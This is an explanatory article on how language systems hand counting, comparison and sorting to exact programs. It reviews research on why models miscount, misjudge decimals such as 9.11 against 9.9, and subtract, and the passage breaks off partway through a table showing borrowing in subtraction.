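# Handing counting, comparison and sorting from language models to exact programs

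## Deciding what to compute and computing it

Answering a question about a text often takes arithmetic as well as reading, such as counting the goals a team scored, comparing the sizes of two towns, or calculating the years between two events. A language model can attempt the whole question by itself, but it sometimes gets the arithmetic wrong. Since about 2020, researchers have built systems in which the model reads the text and writes the arithmetic as a small request, and an ordinary computer program carries out the request exactly and returns the result. AI companies now sell models that can do this, and call the feature "tool use" or "function calling".

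In these systems, the language model still decides which numbers to use and what to do with them before the program adds or sorts them.

### One question in three steps

*Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the division with a report of an American football game and the question "Who kicked the longest field goal in the first half?" (A field goal is a kick between the posts, and match reports give its distance in yards.) The language model writes one simple question, the system obtains an answer to it, and the model then writes the next one with that answer in its input. The loop ends when the model outputs that no questions remain, which here happens after three rounds.

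| Simple question | What it takes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are all the field goals in first half? | Reading | 12, 42 and 33 yards |
| What is the largest value in: 12-yard, 42-yard and 33-yard? | Arithmetic | 42 yards |
| Who kicked the 42-yard field goal? | Reading | Matt Bryant |

A quick way to tell the two kinds apart is to check whether the task can be done without the match report. Listing the field goals or naming the kicker requires the report, while finding the largest of 12, 42 and 33 does not. Listing the first-half kicks is probably the hardest of the three, since a reader has to find every field goal, work out which half each one fell in, and leave out the rest.

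Each simple question in such a chain is a *sub-question*. The *executor* is the program that does the arithmetic. It computes its result exactly and is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. It receives an *operation* (here, the maximum) and the *arguments*, which are the values the operation applies to (12, 42 and 33). The language model chooses the operation and the arguments, a step called *specification*. The executor then carries out the operation, which is called *execution*. A *hand-off* consists of passing a sub-question to the executor and taking its result back.

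Since the model produces text, code called the *parser* has to recognise that "What is the largest value in" means a maximum and extract the three numbers from the rest of the sentence. If the parser finds no operation that it recognises, Dua and colleagues let the language model answer the sub-question instead, as a *fallback*. The fallback handles reading questions such as "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?", but it can also end up handling an oddly worded subtraction.

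An executor can be very small. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier system on which Dua and colleagues drew, used a Python program with three operations. The first subtracts one number or date from another and gives the result in days, months or years. The second subtracts a percentage from 100. The third compares two values and returns one of two names depending on the result. Khot and colleagues built the cover-up test into their training data by leaving the passage slot empty in examples of arithmetic steps.

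An operation's name does not always show whether a program can do it alone or a language model must first read the text. Dua and colleagues list ten operations in the practice questions they generated from Wikipedia tables, including counting, summing, taking differences, finding the k-th largest or smallest value, and filtering. One of their filtering questions names three football clubs and asks which of them had an attendance below 20,000. The attendance figures are in the passage, not the question, so a model has to find them before a program can compare them.

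### Prediction and computation

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Strictly, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters long.

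A language model can answer questions by predicting the next word because answers usually follow questions in its training text. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next word, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is. The model learns arithmetic the same way. One of the textbook's examples of what a model can learn from guessing missing words is a sentence about the square root of 4, where the missing word is 2.

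Unlike a language model, a program finds the maximum of 12, 42 and 33 by comparing the numbers in order. It starts with 12, replaces it with 42 because 42 is larger, and keeps 42 after comparing it with 33. The same procedure works for three million numbers, whether or not anyone has written that list down before.

When a language model predicts a sum, it does something like computing rather than merely looking the answer up in memory. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examined what happens inside models given problems like 143 + 81, and found that they treat addition somewhat like a function: one number acts as the argument, and the model alters the other according to it and the operator. But this process does not guarantee a correct answer. Earlier evaluations, which *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises, found that accuracy on exact multi-digit problems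 falls quickly as the numbers get longer and involve more carries. A small change to the numbers can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, even under deterministic decoding, where the software picks tokens without randomness. Unlike an executor, which is both consistent and correct, a model run this way can give the same wrong answer every time.

The same summary points to a problem with the usual tests. A score on word problems mixes understanding, planning and computation, so a wrong final answer does not show which of them failed. Some notation helps separate the three.

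### Writing the answer as g(S)

Let *S* be the items that a question picks out, and let *g* be the operation that counts, compares or orders them. The answer is then

g(S).

For the longest first-half field goal, S is {12, 42, 33}, g is the maximum, and g(S) = 42, after which one more reading step turns the number into a name. The language model must find S and choose g. The executor only evaluates g. (S is a "set" in the loose sense. If two kicks had both travelled 33 yards, both would have to stay in, and for a subtraction the order of the items matters as well.)

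Another question from Dua and colleagues shows why the distinction matters: "How many field goals did both teams kick in the first half?" The teams kicked field goals of 20, 24 and 53 yards before half-time, and of 30 and 40 yards after it. So S is {20, 24, 53}, g is the count, and the answer is 3.

Dua and colleagues first tried this question with *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its intermediate reasoning in one pass before answering. The model listed all five field goals of the game, when it should have left out those from the second half, and then miscounted the list as 7. An executor would have counted the list correctly and returned 5, but that answer would still be wrong because the list was wrong.

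Successive Prompting, the method that Dua and colleagues propose, answered this question correctly. The model wrote a sub-question about only the first-half field goals, obtained 20, 24 and 53, and then moved on to counting. Dua and colleagues attribute the success to the reading step, because splitting up the question lets the system show the model worked examples that resemble the current sub-question. For this question, a better S helped more than an exact g could have.

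How much a flaw in S matters depends on g. If the model had overlooked the 12-yard kick in the earlier example, the maximum would still have been 42 and the final answer still Matt Bryant, but a count would have been 2 instead of 3. Mistakes can also cancel. In one example from Dua and colleagues, the list of a football club's opponents reads Walsall, Liverpool, Sheffield Wednesday, Oxford United and Portsmouth. The counting request beneath it omits Liverpool and repeats Portsmouth. The error looks like a typo, but the count is 5 either way, so a correct number is weak evidence for a correct list.

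Longer questions require applying g more than once. To find which venue, home or away, had more opponents, the system lists the away opponents and counts 3, lists the home opponents and counts 2, and then takes the larger count. The two counts are the S for the maximum. If the model drops a team from one of the lists, the executor will carry the error through every later step.

### DROP and its score

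The field-goal questions come from DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), a reading test that Dua published with different colleagues in 2019. It contains about 96,000 questions in English. Crowd workers wrote them adversarially, looking for questions that a reading system of the time got wrong. *DROP* describes the task as finding the relevant events in a passage, extracting values from them and applying an operation, in other words g(S). Examples from Dua and colleagues and from Khot and colleagues illustrate the range.

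| Question type | Example | S | g(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Field goals by both teams in the first half | 20, 24, 53 | 3 |
| Maximum | Longest touchdown pass | 22, 8 | 22 |
| Difference | Years until the services sector rebounded | 2003, 2002 | 1 |
| Comparison | Smaller ancestral group, Irish or Italian | 12.2, 6.1 | Italian |
| Complement | Percentage of a population living outside Bangkok | 12.6 | 87.4 |

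In the services question, choosing which years to subtract is harder than subtracting them. The passage reports a fall of 7.8 percent in 2002 and a rebound in 2003, but the question doesn't mention the fall. The model has to infer that it should count from the start of the decline, and so subtract 2002 from 2003.

DROP answers can be numbers, dates or stretches of text, and its main score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Let P be the share of words in the given answer that also occur in the reference answer, and R the share of words in the reference answer that the given answer contains. Then

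F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R),

averaged over all questions. If the reference is "Matt Bryant" and a system answers "Bryant", P is 1, R is 0.5, and the score is about 67. Numbers get no such leniency. *DROP* sets the score to 0 whenever the number in the answer does not match the number in the reference. In the first-half count, the chain-of-thought answer of 7 scores 0, and so does the 5 that an executor would have made of the same list.

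People scored 96.4 on DROP in 2019. LLM Reference's *DROP* page lists a score of 89.1 for R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek described in early 2025. DROP is therefore no longer a good measure of the newest models' abilities, but it is still useful for studying the hand-off, because most of its questions have an S and a g that a reader can write down and check.

### Tool calls, search and checking

Current commercial models hand off work through a *tool call*, which is structured output that names a program and supplies its arguments. The guide to OpenAI's *function calling* describes five steps. An application sends the model a question and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call. The application, not the model, runs the code with the arguments from the call. It then sends the output back to the model and receives either a final answer or another call.

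With structured output, the parser doesn't have to extract numbers from a sentence, but the model still predicts the call. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers add actions such as CALCULATOR() to what a model can generate, and the model produces them token by token like any other text. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks about the weather without naming a place, and the model may fill in New York. The weather program will then report New York's weather correctly, even if the user meant another place.

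Models use the same mechanism to search the web, but search does a different job from arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a run in which a model has to find out what else can control the program that the Apple Remote was designed for. It searches for the remote and learns that the program is called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no page by that name and returns a few similar titles, so the model has to pick the right one and search again. Each search returns new text that the model must read and that may be irrelevant or mistaken, whereas an executor returns only what follows from its arguments. In the notation above, search helps to find S, and the executor evaluates g.

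Checking a finished answer is a separate step. The system of Khot and colleagues generated several possible chains of sub-questions for each question, then used a classifier, a second neural network, to help score the completed chains and pick the best. The classifier had been trained on chains that did and did not lead to the correct answer. On the DROP questions within the system's scope, F1 was 87.9 with the classifier and 80.5 without it. For comparison questions the drop was far larger, from 81.0 to 58.3. The calculator was the same in both runs, so its arithmetic cannot explain the difference. A likely reason is that "less than" and "greater than" are both valid requests, and the calculator evaluates whichever one it receives.

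## Why language models miscount

In Dua and colleagues' example, a model that can summarise the whole match made the odd mistake of counting five field goals as 7, even though it had already listed them.

Researchers have offered three explanations. Tokens may hide the things the model has to count. The model's internal representation may lack room for separate tallies of many kinds of item. Or the model may form the right count internally but output a different number. Each explanation has some support, though for different tasks.

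Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and revises those numbers in a fixed series of layers. Each layer combines *attention*, which moves information between positions in the text, with an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. The output of the last layer determines the next token.

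### Letters hidden inside tokens

A language model receives the word "strawberry" as tokens, which are chunks of text, rather than as ten separate letters. If the first token is "str", the model can learn that this token contains an r only if its training text somehow indicates it.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested this explanation by writing strings in four layouts that don't change the correct count. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to count one letter in random strings of a's and b's, with tools switched off. In a solid string such as "abbab", the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) merges two to four letters at a time. Spaces or commas keep the letters apart, but the tokenizer often merges a letter with the adjacent space or comma. Putting each letter in quotation marks, with commas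 between the letters, gives each one its own token.

The model either answered immediately or first wrote out a running count, letter by letter. The table shows the percentage of strings in which it counted the letter "a" correctly, out of 1,000 strings per length range.

| Layout | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, at once | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
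| Solid | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

When GPT-4o mini wrote out its count, it got 2 percent of the longer strings right if they were solid and 56 percent if commas separated the letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, improved from 50.6 to 91.4 percent with commas on strings of the same length. When GPT-4o mini miscounted the a's in long solid strings, its answer was always too low, which also fits the explanation that it overlooks letters inside tokens.

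But when GPT-4o mini answered at once, it failed on the longer strings in every layout, so hidden letters cannot fully explain the errors. Zhang and colleagues point to the transformer's fixed number of layers, which limits how many times it can update an internal tally before it has to produce output. If the model writes the tally down, the number comes back as input, and the model can continue counting from there.

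Tokenization also explains miscounts in lists of words much less well. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,300 prompts to seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Each prompt asked for the number of items in a bracketed list of 3 to 15. The items were common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words in mixed scripts, or random strings of letters and digits.

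All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the idea that more tokens per item make counting harder. But random strings are also easier to tell apart, as Ait Hou and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison does not show that the input plays no part in miscounting. The two experiments are still compatible. When one token contains several items, the model does not receive them separately, but splitting one item across several tokens seems to do little harm.

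### Room for separate tallies

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked what a transformer needs to count exactly how often a given token occurs in a sequence. The answer depends on how many numbers make up each embedding (*d*) and how many different tokens are in the vocabulary (*m*).

Exact counting is easy if the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are kinds of token (d ≥ m), because each kind can have its own dimension. With three kinds, a could be (1, 0, 0), b (0, 1, 0) and c (0, 0, 1). Adding up the sequence a a b a c then gives (3, 1, 1), the counts of all three kinds, and the MLP only has to read off the right entry. Attention takes an average rather than a sum, so the model also needs some information about the sequence's length. One layer is enough for a sequence of any length.

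If d < m, the tallies interfere with one another. For example, if the same three kinds are represented with only two numbers, with c as (0.7, 0.7), every c adds 0.7 to the tallies of both a and b. Yehudai and colleagues prove that once m is at least 2d, no choice of embeddings makes this method count correctly in every case. For some sequences of n tokens, its error grows at least as fast as √n.

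A model with d < m can still count by another method, which uses attention to pick out only the tokens that match the one in question. If there are k of them, each receives a weight of 1/k, and the MLP converts 1/k back into k. This works with far smaller embeddings, but the MLP has to tell apart values as close as 1/99 and 1/100, which differ by only about 0.0001. The width it needs to do this grows in proportion to n.

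A more general result covers transformers with any number of layers. Take n copies of token A followed by one more A, and compare them with n copies of token B followed by an A. The correct counts of A differ by n. When a vocabulary crowds many tokens into few dimensions, though, some pair A and B must have almost the same embedding. The model will then give almost the same answer to both sequences, unless its weights are large enough to magnify the tiny difference. For at least one sequence of this kind, the error is no smaller than

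n/2 − C / (m^(1/d) − 1),

where C depends on the size of the weights and the number of layers. As m grows with d fixed, the subtracted term shrinks and the error approaches n/2. The network can avoid this only if its weights grow as well, and Yehudai and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to find such solutions.

Their experiments are broadly consistent with this. They trained small transformers with embeddings of 16, 32 and 64 numbers on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. As the vocabulary grew, the error rose until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Bigger embeddings and extra layers delayed this but did not prevent it.

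It is less clear how much this explains about commercial models. Crowding matters when a model must distinguish many kinds of token. A model counting the a's in "a, a, a" only has to distinguish a letter from a comma, so crowding should hardly affect it. The model could still need more precision as the list gets longer.

### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave this task to 205 models. They showed each model a row of a's separated by commas, asked how many there were, and told it to return a single integer. With tools off, they tested each length once, starting from 1, and counted an answer as right only if it was exact. Where they could, they measured a model twice, once with reasoning on (the model writes a long chain of thought before answering) and once with it off, for 296 measurements in all.

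They define *counting capacity* as the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of this, since in 284 of the 296 measurements the model went on to answer correctly at some greater length. Instead, Dai and Fan fit two accuracy rates to the whole record. Suppose a scan covers t lengths. Cut it after the k-th, and let r₁ and r₂ be the numbers of right answers before and after the cut. The accuracy rates are then p₁ = r₁/k and p₂ = r₂/(t − k), and the log-likelihood of the record is

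ℓ(k) = r₁ ln p₁ + (k − r₁) ln(1 − p₁) + r₂ ln p₂ + (t − k − r₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The counting capacity is the length at the cut k that maximizes ℓ(k), provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. The fit must also beat a single constant rate by more than ln t, to rule out accidental boundaries.

For example, suppose a model is right at lengths 1 to 6 except 3, and wrong at lengths 7 to 12 except 9. A cut after 6 leaves one exception among the six lengths on each side, and ℓ(6) is about −5.4, higher than for any other cut. A single rate of one half for all twelve lengths gives −8.3. The improvement of 2.9 exceeds ln 12, about 2.5, so the capacity is 6, whereas the first-error rule would have given 2.

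Every model whose scan ended because of wrong answers had a finite capacity. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Scans that ended because the model used up its output allowance give only a lower limit. Capacity has grown slowly and unevenly. The median was 35 items for the four models from 2023 and 56 for models from 2026, while the amount of text that the typical model could take in grew about eightyfold. Claude Opus 4.6 had a capacity of about 620 items, but its successor, Opus 4.7, had a capacity of only about 157.

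The models' accuracy drops abruptly as the row gets longer. Claude Fable 5, for instance, was right at least 80 percent of the time at 313 items and at most 20 percent of the time by 345. In the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, this drop typically spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity. The boundary is fairly repeatable, but two scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent, so small differences between models mean little.

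The wrong answers also follow a pattern. Some are off by a constant amount, often a round number, and others are the same round number whatever the true length. In one scan, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model with a capacity of 352, made 47 errors past the boundary, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit of the count, it was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths up to 479, so it was still tracking the units correctly. Its answers were still 100 too low when it wrote them in English words, which rules out a mistake in writing the final digits but not a mistake in the earlier reasoning.

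The choice of symbols affected how far a model could count, sometimes greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas between the a's but only to 19 with section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, differences between models accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and the way the sequence was written accounted for 6 percent. The number of tokens per item explained about 1 percent of the variation within models, which is further evidence against token load as a general explanation.

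### When written steps help

Dai and Fan tested 77 models that they could verifiably run both with and without reasoning. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many output tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Tight output limits do not explain this. In 16 of the pairs, the reasoning version had reached its output limit, and when Dai and Fan quadrupled the limit for those versions, the median rose by only one item.

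Yet the same models that miscounted identical letters handled other long procedures well. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of about 89, followed roughly 300 links of a shuffled chain in which each word pointed to another, and kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions.

Writing down a running total helps a language model when the model can find its place in the prompt again. In a list of instructions such as "add 5" and "subtract 3", the model can write each new total next to a copy of the instruction, then use the copy to find that line in the prompt and move to the next one. In a row of a's, the model can write "37 so far", but nothing in the prompt marks the thirty-seventh a. To find the next one, it would have to count the first 37 again, which is the task it was already trying to do.

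The reasoning texts show what happens instead. Dai and Fan read 697 that had led to wrong answers. In 434, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning at all. In 247, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence, or a numbered list, and counted that. The copy often stopped at a round number, and one ran to 1,000 before the model remarked that it still had to count the actual string. (Some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, and the visible text need not reflect how a model reached its answer, so these figures describe the texts rather than the computation.)

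The difficulty disappears when the items differ from each other. Ait Hou and colleagues told three of the models they tested to list the items before giving the number. On lists of 10 to 15 common words, accuracy rose to 98–100 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B, and to 97–100 percent for OLMo 2 32B, which had previously failed almost completely. When the words differ, the model can check each one it writes against the prompt.

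Zhang and colleagues did see large gains from written steps on strings made only of a's and b's, but those strings were short, and the mixture of letters gives a model at least some landmarks. The median in Dai and Fan's experiment also hides large changes in both directions. Several DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 items when answering immediately reached at least 70 with reasoning and a large output allowance, while Gemma 4 26B fell from 83 to about 40. Written counting seems to have its own limit, so models that count poorly without it have the most to gain.

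### The right count inside, the wrong answer outside

Ait Hou and colleagues found that language models miscount in different ways, which would not be expected if they all simply lost track of items as lists grew. Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5 percent of lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-range numbers, and 99 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's errors on common words were undercounts. Qwen and Gemma still made odd-even errors when the prompt asked how many arguments they would pass to a tool.

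To find out whether such a model has the right count somewhere inside it, researchers use a *linear probe*. They record the model's internal numbers h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on at the point where it is about to answer, and fit a weighted sum of them,

estimated count = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b,

to the true counts for some of the prompts. They then round the estimate and test it on prompts that they left out of the fitting.

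Ait Hou and colleagues used 520 lists of common words to test whether a probe could recover the true count from a model's internal state. Among the lists that a model had counted wrongly, the probe recovered the true count in 85 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model. A probe fitted to shuffled counts was right in about 7 percent of cases, and always guessing the most common count would have been right in 11 to 26 percent. They also fitted a probe to the number that the model actually gave, and it recovered that number for only 40 to 76 percent of the same errors. The true count was therefore easier to read from the model's internal state than the wrong answer it was about to give.

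A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form. It does not show that the model uses that information, because the researchers choose the probe's weights. It also does not show that the model has a general-purpose counter. A probe fitted to lists of 3 to 10 items gave roughly 10 for every list of 11 to 15 items and was never right on those longer lists.

In lists of common words, the number of items also rises with the length of the text, so a probe for the count might be detecting length instead. Dai and Fan separated the two in six open-weight models by mixing the target item with others. They could read the count and the total length independently, which suggests that the models represent the count itself.

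Dai and Fan also tested whether the models use the count that the probe reads. Changing that number at the final position almost never changed the answer, but changing more of the internal state did. They took the internal states for the last eight to twelve items of one sequence, put them into another, and let the count continue. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the answer continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 test cases. Two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. These models do carry a count forward, but the answer doesn't depend on the direction that a probe finds just before it.

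Past a model's counting capacity, its internal count also becomes less accurate. In the early layers, the probe's reading still rose with the true number, but more slowly than before. In the last layer, it fell as the true number rose. None of the readings was exact. The evidence that a model has the right count internally is therefore strong for short lists, but much weaker for the long rows on which Dai and Fan's models failed.

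Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tried to find the component that causes the wrong answer. Given the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answer 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answers 14. In all three models, a probe could still read the count well at the layers where the wrong answer formed. Venkatesh then converted the internal state at each layer into the number the model would output if it stopped there. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading number switched from 12 to 8 in the MLP of layer 14 of 16.

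Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites a correctly encoded count, but the removal experiments show only that such blocks push the models toward particular wrong answers, and removing them doesn't reliably produce the right answer. With this block switched off, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and changed to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. In the 3B model, replacing a late block's output with its average on other lists corrected the answers for 9 and 11 words, but gave 11 for a list of 10 and 13 for a list of 12. This part of the study used a single prompt per condition.

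Ait Hou and colleagues got a similar result. Reversing and halving the output of a late MLP corrected 20 to 25 percent of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models, but only about 5 percent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. When they applied the change to all of Qwen 32B's answers, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

### From rows of letters to facts in documents

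A football report contains a handful of field goals, far fewer than 50, and each has its own distance and kicker, unlike the identical letters in a row of a's. A model can list the field goals and check the list against the text, so counting capacity is rarely what limits it on DROP's questions.

Other features of documents make counting harder. The model must decide which things to count, and it may do this badly even when the number is small. In Dai and Fan's mixed sequences, where the target appeared among other items, accuracy fell to between 10 and 48 percent at counts that the same models handled easily in uniform rows. The models had to answer immediately. In Venkatesh's test, Qwen2.5 3B counted ten apples correctly but still answered 10 when one of the ten words was "banana". When Ait Hou and colleagues put their lists into a paragraph about a warehouse inventory, Qwen 2.5 32B got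 only 13 percent of the even-length lists right, though it had done well on them before.

The RIKER test, from *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025), is closer to ordinary office work. Roig filled a database with invented people, companies and contracts, then generated leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions concern a single document, such as what the monthly rent is in a lease. *Aggregation* questions draw on several, such as how many leases a given landlord has. The test came in three sizes, with 110 documents (about 32,000 tokens), 369 (128,000) and 637 (200,000). Each cell below gives percent accuracy on single-document questions, then on aggregation questions.

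| Model | 110 documents | 369 documents | 637 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4 / 92.6 | 94.0 / 80.8 | 88.8 / 59.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2 / 95.5 | 92.3 / 75.5 | 83.5 / 55.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 90.2 / 85.5 | 89.4 / 61.3 | 80.5 / 52.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 86.6 / 87.5 | 83.4 / 51.9 | 75.5 / 46.9 |

With 110 documents, these models did about as well on aggregation as on single facts, and Qwen3-235B did better on aggregation. With 637 documents, all four models scored 28 to 29 points lower on aggregation than on single facts. Models that can still find one fact in a large collection evidently have much more trouble combining many facts.

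These scores measure more than counting. Aggregation covers six kinds of question: counting, sums and averages, comparisons, lists, questions with several steps, and questions about periods of time. A wrong answer may come from a missed document, a misread fact or faulty arithmetic, and Roig does not treat these as one kind of failure.

The largest collection contains only 60 leases, divided among various landlords, so most of the correct counts must be well below 60. Dai and Fan put the capacity of Qwen3-Next-80B at 37 or 40, depending on the version. It therefore seems unlikely that the model often ran out of capacity on the lease questions. It more likely missed some of the leases, an error that an executor cannot correct.

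## Why comparison, subtraction and sorting go wrong

To compare, subtract or sort field goal distances, a model must treat 42 yards as longer than 33, which it doesn't need to do to count the field goals. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of basic number skills, separates two abilities that these operations use. Representing a number means linking its written form to its size, so that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% count as the same quantity and 0.6 counts as more. Carrying out a procedure means getting the right digits when adding or subtracting, even with numbers longer than any in the training text.

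An executor takes over the procedure but, as Ni points out, handing off arithmetic does not remove the need to represent numbers properly.

Ni classifies errors in comparison and sorting as failures of representation, and errors in subtraction as failures of procedure. The experiments only partly fit this classification, because in some of them a model's internal state contained the right answer but the model wrote a wrong one, much as Ait Hou and colleagues found with counting.

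### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

Many language models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Ni and *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) both attribute this error to tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". If the model compares the last tokens as whole numbers, it will judge 9.11 to be greater because 11 is greater than 9.

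This explanation doesn't cover every error, because some occur even when the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Qwen2.5 models receive every digit as its own token, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) notes. Yet *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints a chain of thought in which Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8 and reasons that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

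The tokenization explanation also predicts errors that do not occur. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose tokenizer does keep whole numbers up to 999 as single tokens, on five pairs of decimals. In every pair the number with more decimal places was the smaller one, so a model that compared last tokens should have failed on all five. In a question-and-answer layout, Llama failed on 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11, but got 8.7 against 8.12, 7.85 against 7.9 and 3.4 against 3.25 right.

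The prompt's layout also affected the result. The model compared 9.8 with 9.11 incorrectly in all 1,000 runs with question-and-answer markers and correctly in all 1,000 with a plainer prompt. Sandoval had switched randomness off, so repeating a prompt adds little to the first run. Copying layer 10's attention patterns from the plainer prompt into the question-and-answer one corrected the answer for this pair, but not for 10.9 and 10.11. The model can evidently compare 9.8 with 9.11, but something about the question-and-answer layout stops it.

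Another explanation, which Sandoval takes from earlier work by Levy and Geva, is that models represent a number as a string of digits rather than as a value. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found traces of both kinds of representation. Cacioli measured the distances between language models' internal states for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. The logarithm of a number's size explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in these distances, and the number of digits explained 8 to 15 percent.

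*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found that models' internal states for one-digit and two-digit numbers are further apart than the numbers' difference in size would predict. The gap appears even in Llama-3, which reads both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so how a number is written seems to affect its representation even when the token count stays the same. That makes a digit-based error plausible, but nobody has shown that this effect causes the 9.11 mistake across models.

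Written reasoning can also prevent the mistake. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) shows a small DeepSeek model comparing 8.11 with 8.9. The model rewrote 0.9 as 0.90, compared 0.11 with 0.90, and answered correctly. This counts against Ni's view that a chain of thought cannot repair a number the tokenizer has split badly, since the model can rewrite the number in a form that is easier to compare.

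### Comparing across notations

Comparison gets harder when two numbers are written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² (which is 570) and 580. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,600 questions of this kind, after showing each model one worked example. Their accuracy ranged from 50 percent, which is chance, to 70 percent. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, scored 94 percent.

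When both numbers used the same notation, the models were right every time. This is consistent with the 9.11 error because random pairs of numbers rarely share a whole-number part, so a test built from them would contain few cases like 9.11 and 9.9. Most of DROP's comparisons, such as 12.2 against 6.1 percent, are also easy because the whole-number parts differ.

Yuchi and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each of the seven models to predict which number was larger from the model's internal state at the end of the question. The probes were right on 93.5 to 98.9 percent of the pairs. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own was widest for Llama-2-7B, at 98.4 percent versus 50.8 percent.

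The test was somewhat uneven, because the probes were trained on 8,000 pairs while the models were given only one example. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models further on the same pairs, the models' average score rose from 57.3 to 91.6 percent, closing most of the gap.

In another version of the training, they added the probe's own error to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss.

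This rewards the model for making the order of the two numbers easier to read from its internal state. The average rose further, to 94.8 percent, though Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal representations lead to better answers. The improvement supports this conclusion, but it is much smaller than the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

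Some of the original errors had little to do with numbers. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the answer in the worked example, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the example's two numbers, its choices switched too. Showing the models five examples removed this bias, but they were still unreliable when the numbers differed by less than about 7 percent. On those pairs, the small models did no better than guessing, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version scored 75 to 85 percent.

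Models have similar trouble comparing quantities written in words or with units. Cacioli asked models to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B could reliably tell them apart only when they differed by about 20 percent or more. Both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance on durations and distances in mixed units, even though their internal states arranged those quantities by size.

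### Borrowing, alignment and the minus sign

Subtraction depends on the order of its arguments, and with longer numbers, as in 12,003 − 4,567, it also requires borrowing. The usual method starts from the right. In each column, it subtracts the second number's digit from the first's, then subtracts 1 more if the previous column borrowed. If the result is negative, it adds 10 and borrows 1 from the next column.

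| Column | Calculation | Digit of the answer | Borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 − 7 = −4 | 6 | 1 |
| Tens | 0 − 6 − 1 = −7 | 3 | 1 |
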